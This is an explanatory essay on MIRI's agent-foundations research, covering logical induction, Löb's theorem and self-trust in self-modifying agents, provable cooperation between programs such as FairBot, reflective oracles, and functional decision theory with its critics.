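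A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and the axioms prove that at least one of the sentences is true without proving either. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once that proof appears, the 20 shares together are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The criterion thus penalises inconsistent prices even when the trader doesn't know which sentence is true.

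The criterion weakens the "Dutch book" argument for ordinary probability theory, which holds that a rational person's betting odds should never guarantee a bookmaker a profit. Taken literally, the argument requires a person to know every logical fact, since a bookmaker could profit from any single fact the person didn't know. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bookmaker to strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time.

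### How to build one

The paper proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The main difficulty is that each day's trades depend on that day's prices, which must in turn take the trades into account. For example, a sentence might say that its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which trading could settle. But strategies must be continuous, so a trader who switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

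The first part of the construction is a market maker, which sets prices against a single known trader. A rule could raise a sentence's price if the trader would buy it and lower the price if the trader would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. By brute-force search, a program can find prices close enough to these to hold the trader's gain on day n to at most 2^–n dollars. The gains over all days total at most $1.

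There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the construction combines them into one "trading firm". The firm numbers the traders and admits one more each day. For every trader and every whole-dollar budget, it runs a copy of the trader, scaling down the trades so that the copy never loses more than its budget. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^–(k+b), which keeps the firm's total losses finite. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and so could the firm. But the market maker sets prices so that the firm never gains more than $1 over its lifetime, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

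### What the criterion guarantees

Many of the paper's proofs work by showing that a simple trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some good property. For example, prices must converge, because if the price of a sentence kept falling below one level and rising back above a higher one, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. The limiting prices are also coherent.

The more useful guarantees are about statements that have not yet been proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for any given input is to run the program. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" will approach 1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. The probabilities it assigns to the three separate outputs will also add up to nearly 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this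 to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

When truth values look random to every efficient method, a logical inductor assigns probabilities that approach the observed frequency. It therefore passes the Benford test, under the same kind of assumption that the digits have no usable pattern. It also satisfies inductive coherence, which the paper calls a much weaker notion.

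A logical inductor can also handle claims about itself. For sentences of the form "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Its probability that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length approaches 1, even if that length grows each day as fast as any computable function. Its probability that the axioms are consistent with no limit on length stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor disprove this.

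"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and its algorithm has the first 12. The algorithm cannot have the 13th, certainty about a general claim after seeing all its instances, because earlier work had proved this incompatible with some of the others. It also lacks efficiency and the ability to choose which questions to think about. It remains unclear whether the algorithm has the last two, which concern reasoning about impossible hypotheticals and using old evidence to support new theories.

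### What it does not guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues write that "logical inductors are not intended for practical use". The algorithm is impractical because each day's prices require a brute-force search against a growing mixture of traders. They call the running time "abysmal" and give no definite figure, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

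The guarantees also place almost no constraint on prices on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. No one can compute in advance how long to wait for a good answer, either. A program that could calculate when the price of each theorem would be permanently close to $1 could also decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for theories of this strength. This limit applies to every logical inductor, however it is constructed.

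The paper also could not prove that a logical inductor gives reasonable answers about impossible hypotheticals, though it might do so before it sees a proof that they are impossible. Before 1994, for example, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. The missing guarantee matters for decision theory, where an agent has to consider what would follow from actions it will not take.

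The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will be useful in the way Solomonoff induction has been. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, claims only that the criterion captures "a portion of" good reasoning about logical facts.

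### What outsiders made of it

The paper quickly attracted attention outside MIRI. The research list in the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) begins with discussions of the paper on Shtetl-Optimized, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, and on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics. Aaronson's earlier argument that logical uncertainty requires the theory of computational complexity was one of the paper's inspirations.

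Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews of three MIRI papers, including the one on HOL, raised the question of whether the work was relevant to real AI systems. One passage said MIRI believed that robust reasoning in practice would be "meaningfully analogous" to logical reasoning, so that obstacles to finding proofs would also be obstacles for real systems. MIRI rejected this description in a reply that Open Philanthropy published. It said that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic and need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, but that any generally intelligent system would face problems where it could not work out all the consequences of what it knew.

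The reply does not defend the particular results, though, because a guarantee that allows any finite number of terrible days gives little assurance about a system that will run for only a finite time.

Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research it reviewed, but still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. MIRI announced the grant in the same issue as "Logical Induction". In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded a further $3.75 million over three years. One main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher outside MIRI. Another was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but now saw a stronger case that the work might be extremely valuable.

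## Decision theory and trust in smarter successors

An agent that plans to build a smarter successor has to reason about a program much like itself, and so does an agent playing against a copy of itself. MIRI classed the first problem under Vingean reflection and the second under decision theory, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, matters in both. It rules out the most natural way for an agent to trust its successor, and it also allows two programs to cooperate when each will do so only if it can prove that the other will.

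### How Löb's theorem blocks trust

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examine the difficulty in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using a deliberately cautious design. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent should do at least as well as its default.

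Now suppose the component suggests switching to a new version of the program, which has an equally good default and checks suggestions in the same way. The agent needs a proof that the new version will do at least as well as its default. The obvious argument goes like this:

1. The new version's code shows that it will either take its default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
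2. If it takes the default, there is nothing more to show.
3. If it has proved that another action is at least as good, then that action really is at least as good.
4. Either way, the new version does at least as well as its default.

The third step fails because it requires the agent's formal system to prove statements of the form "if the successor's system proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. So if the agent and its successor use the same system, the agent could prove that any action, however terrible, is at least as good as the default. It could also prove "0 = 1", so the system would be inconsistent.

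An agent with consistent axioms therefore cannot take the third step, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle, and it has to reject even obviously harmless rewrites that depend on this argument.

Letting the agent trust itself causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. If it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. An agent that trusts its future self concludes that waiting is fine. It reaches the same conclusion at every later moment, so it never presses the button. An agent with standard axioms cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The obstacle prevents the failure in this case, so a solution has to remove the obstacle without bringing the paradox back.

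Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. One is a stack of formal systems, each with an added axiom that the system below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts seven levels up can approve a successor on the sixth level, but after seven rewrites it reaches the bottom and has to stop. The other is an infinite sequence of systems in which each one can show that the next is trustworthy, so the rewrites never have to stop. This trust covers only claims that a computer could check one moment at a time, such as "the AI never destroys the world".

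Real AI systems do not choose most of their actions by formal proof, and Fallenstein and Soares concede that their model is unrealistic in this respect. But they point out that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same procrastination paradox. This is some evidence that the problem is not limited to formal logic, though it comes from only one alternative system.

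### Self-trust in working software

In the January 2016 paper, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented one step of this kind of trust, the principle "if P is provable, then P", in the proof assistant HOL4. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents HOL from proving its own consistency, so they had to assume that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove that one exists.

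Kumar and others had already shown that anything provable in the inner copy of HOL is true in every model of it, meaning under every interpretation of its symbols that fits the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar used the large cardinal to build one model in which inner statements mean the same as their outer counterparts. If a statement is provable in the inner copy, it is true in this model, so its outer counterpart is also true. Their software proves the match term by term. Given "the successor of x", for example, it produces a theorem that the inner and outer versions agree.

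The inner copy cannot use the large-cardinal assumption again to justify a copy of its own, so this gives only one step of trust. The paper extends the method to "model polymorphism", which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and allows a self-modifying system to use the principle many times. MIRI wrote that the next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL that reasoned this way, but none of the surviving lists announces them. Open Philanthropy's external reviewer noted that the paper had no case study using the principle.

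*Vingean Reflection*, a forum report on a MIRI summer workshop, explains that model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself on only some of its goals. An agent facing a hard decision might see its copy choose an action in the same situation. It could not save time by taking the same action, even if it could prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions. Under most of the designs, an agent would also be unable to rely on a theorem it had proved a week earlier and written in a notebook.

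One commenter doubted that an agent should imitate its copy at all. If somebody told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, the agent might conclude that the action must be safe and take it. The author then specified that the copy must have reached its decision independently.

Researchers were still working on the obstacle years after these lists appeared. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concludes that guarantees of reliable self-improvement cannot hold uniformly without limits on computation, but that designers can recover them by limiting how a system evaluates changes and how many it considers.

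### Cooperation by proof

The April 2016 paper is also about limits on computation. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then earn 2 points each, but adding a comment to one program's code would make both defect. Critch's FairBot can also cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. It searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

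When FairBot plays against itself, the two copies cooperate for large enough k. This is surprising because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, which suggests that both searches should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if P has a proof of at most k characters, then P is true. An implication of the same form, "if P is provable, then P", would have made the self-modifying agent "prove" false statements. In this case the program's own behaviour makes the implication true, and P can be proved from it using Löb's theorem.

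Löb's original theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas FairBot only looks for proofs of up to k characters. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. Suppose a formal system proves, for every k, that a statement p(k) is true whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For a reasonably efficient proof system, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit is k, which does grow faster than that, so the result applies to it.

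The programs need not be identical. Critch shows that any two programs will cooperate with each other if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, as long as they search far enough and allow extra length for long opponents. FairBot is also hard to exploit, because it will find no proof of cooperation if its opponent is going to defect.

The phrase "bounded agents" might make the result sound more practical than it is. Critch limits the length of proofs rather than the time it takes to find them, and no computer could search blindly through every text of even a few hundred characters. The theorem also gives no figure for the threshold.

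### Programs that predict each other

A program can find out what another program will do by proof or by simulation, but simulation fails if the two programs simulate each other. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) replaces simulation with an idealised source of answers called a reflective oracle. Given a program and a number p, the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the same oracle.

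The oracle avoids paradox because its definition allows it to answer randomly when the true probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever is less likely according to the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time. The true probability is then exactly p, which is 1/2 here, so neither answer is wrong.

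"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", listed in July 2016, applies these oracles to agents that learn about one another. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each strategy its opponent might use. It can learn to predict the opponent if it gave the true strategy a starting probability above zero, a condition called the "grain of truth". The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set the opponent is using.

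*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It starts with a set of strategies that each cooperate until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. Once the set includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

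Leike and colleagues consider every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. This set includes all ordinary computable strategies, and it also contains the best response to beliefs about the strategies in the set.

Agents with a grain of truth may still fail to learn to play well if they do not know which game they are in. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins show the same side and the other wins when they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, and both could do better. But if each began almost certain that any other behaviour would bring zero reward forever, neither would try anything else.

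The paper's main result therefore uses Thompson sampling, which makes agents explore more. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. These agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. A program can approximate the required oracle ever more closely, but it cannot determine when an answer has become accurate. Logical induction has the same limitation.

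Reflective oracles give a firmer basis to ordinary game theory, in which the only equilibrium of a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. Critch's programs can cooperate because they can read each other's code and each program's choice affects what the other can prove.

### When extra computing power leaves an agent poorer

Critch noticed that FairBot is awkward for causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it physically causes. No program can collect 3 points by defecting against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. But suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so causal reasoning suggests that one of them would gain by printing "defect" and collecting 3 points.

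Critch compares this to Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of an agent. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Agents that reason causally take both, since the contents are already fixed, and usually get $1,000. Agents that take only the second box usually get $1,000,000.

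The May 2016 list includes a post, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, about the "agent simulates predictor" problem. In this problem, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program but can reason about its general design. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out what it predicted.

Suppose the agent takes whichever option its beliefs associate with more money. If it is too slow to simulate the predictor, it knows only that the prediction will probably match its choice. It expects about $1,000,000 from taking one box and about $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one box. The predictor can work this out from the agent's design and puts the $1,000,000 in the box.

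With a faster computer, the same agent simulates the predictor before choosing. If it learns that the box is full, taking both boxes gives it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it learns that the box is empty, taking both gives it $1,000 instead of nothing. It therefore takes both in either case. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the box empty. The agent ends up with $1,000, which is $999,000 less than it would have received with the slower computer.

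The agent could avoid the loss by ignoring what it learned from the simulation. Soares and Fallenstein had already suggested Wei Dai's updateless decision theory as a promising start. An updateless agent chooses a policy for every situation as if it had not yet observed which one it was in, and then sticks to it. But a simulation result is a mathematical fact rather than an observation of the world, so an agent that ignores it needs a way to reason as if it did not know that fact.

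### The 2017 posts

In "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory", listed in May 2017, Scott Garrabrant explained why logical induction was not enough for decision theory. It had looked like a natural tool because it assigns probabilities to unproved claims.

One obstacle is that an agent never sees the results of actions it does not take. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, but takes the $5 because its market of traders wrongly prices the $10 option as worthless. Any bet on what would have happened if it had taken the $10 is called off, so the traders who were wrong lose nothing and the mistake can last forever. The agent could correct it by occasionally acting at random, but random actions can be harmful, and their results may differ from those of a deliberate choice, especially if somebody is predicting the agent. "Density Zero Exploration", from the September list, concerns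 experiments so rare that their share of all decisions shrinks towards zero.

The other obstacle is a lack of updatelessness about computations. Suppose a deal depends on a remote digit of π. If the digit is even, the agent receives $10,000, but only if it would pay $100 if the digit were odd. Before anyone computes the digit, agreeing to pay is worth an average of $4,950. Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, paying looks like a pure loss. A logical inductor's prices reflect the digit as soon as it is proved. Going back to earlier prices would remove that information, but also all the useful mathematics the inductor had learned since then.

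"An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions", listed a month later in the *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017), was aimed at this second obstacle, but difficulties with logical updatelessness remained. Abram Demski therefore proposed a simpler workaround in "Policy Selection Solves Most Problems", which MIRI listed in December.

Demski's agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on whatever the inductor concludes after running for longer. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction. The policy that looks best at that point is to take one box whatever the simulation later shows, so the agent adopts it and receives $1,000,000.

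The method depends heavily on when the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too early, its prices may be close to nonsense, but if it waits too long, it may already know the prediction, and the original problem returns. No single stopping time suits every predictor. Demski thought policy selection got around many of the standard problems but did not provide the insight that a real solution would.

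### Functional decision theory and its critics

While the forum posts looked for an algorithm, MIRI presented the underlying philosophy in two papers. The Future of Life Institute's reprint of the April 2017 issue introduces "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, as the case for functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) set out the theory at length that October. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. A predictor or a copy of the agent that computes the same function would produce the same output.

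The first paper takes its title from an old puzzle. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death uses an appointment book that predicts almost perfectly where each person will be. The man can stay, or pay to travel to Aleppo. A causal reasoner who plans to stay expects Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but once he plans to leave, Damascus looks safer. An FDT agent recognises that the prediction will match its decision either way, so it stays and saves the fare.

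Yudkowsky and Soares compare FDT with causal decision theory and with evidential decision theory, which recommends whatever action would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory recommends taking both and earns less. Evidential decision theory does worse than FDT in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. It recommends not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, whereas FDT doesn't recommend against smoking.

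Causal and evidential decision theory both do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver who can read people accurately will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. Causal and evidential agents would have no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves them behind. The driver rescues FDT agents because they would pay.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) also had FDT agents compete directly against agents using the other theories in an evolutionary simulation, and reported that the FDT agents performed well. This is evidence that the disposition is advantageous in such a setting, but a critic can accept that and still deny that the disposition is rational.

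Probably the strongest published objection to FDT is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent painfully if the agent takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to choose the right one. If she had expected the agent to choose the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

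Defenders reply that the case describes an almost impossible error. Agents disposed to take the left box nearly always find it empty and save $100, and only one in a trillion trillion dies. Judged in advance, that disposition is better for anyone who values their life at less than $10^26. MacAskill's point, however, is that the agent chooses when it already knows that the bomb is there and that $100 would save its life.

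The disagreement is therefore about whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate dispositions or individual acts. The defence is stronger as advice to someone designing an agent, who chooses its disposition beforehand, than as advice to the agent facing the bomb.

FDT also has a gap separate from this dispute. An agent must use logical counterfactuals to compare the possible outputs of its function, and "Cheating Death in Damascus" acknowledges that a full version of the theory would need an account of them. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had asked whether a program still counts as a copy if somebody rewrites it in another language, or if it makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Nobody can turn FDT into a general algorithm without answering those questions, and the forum posts of 2017 had not answered them.
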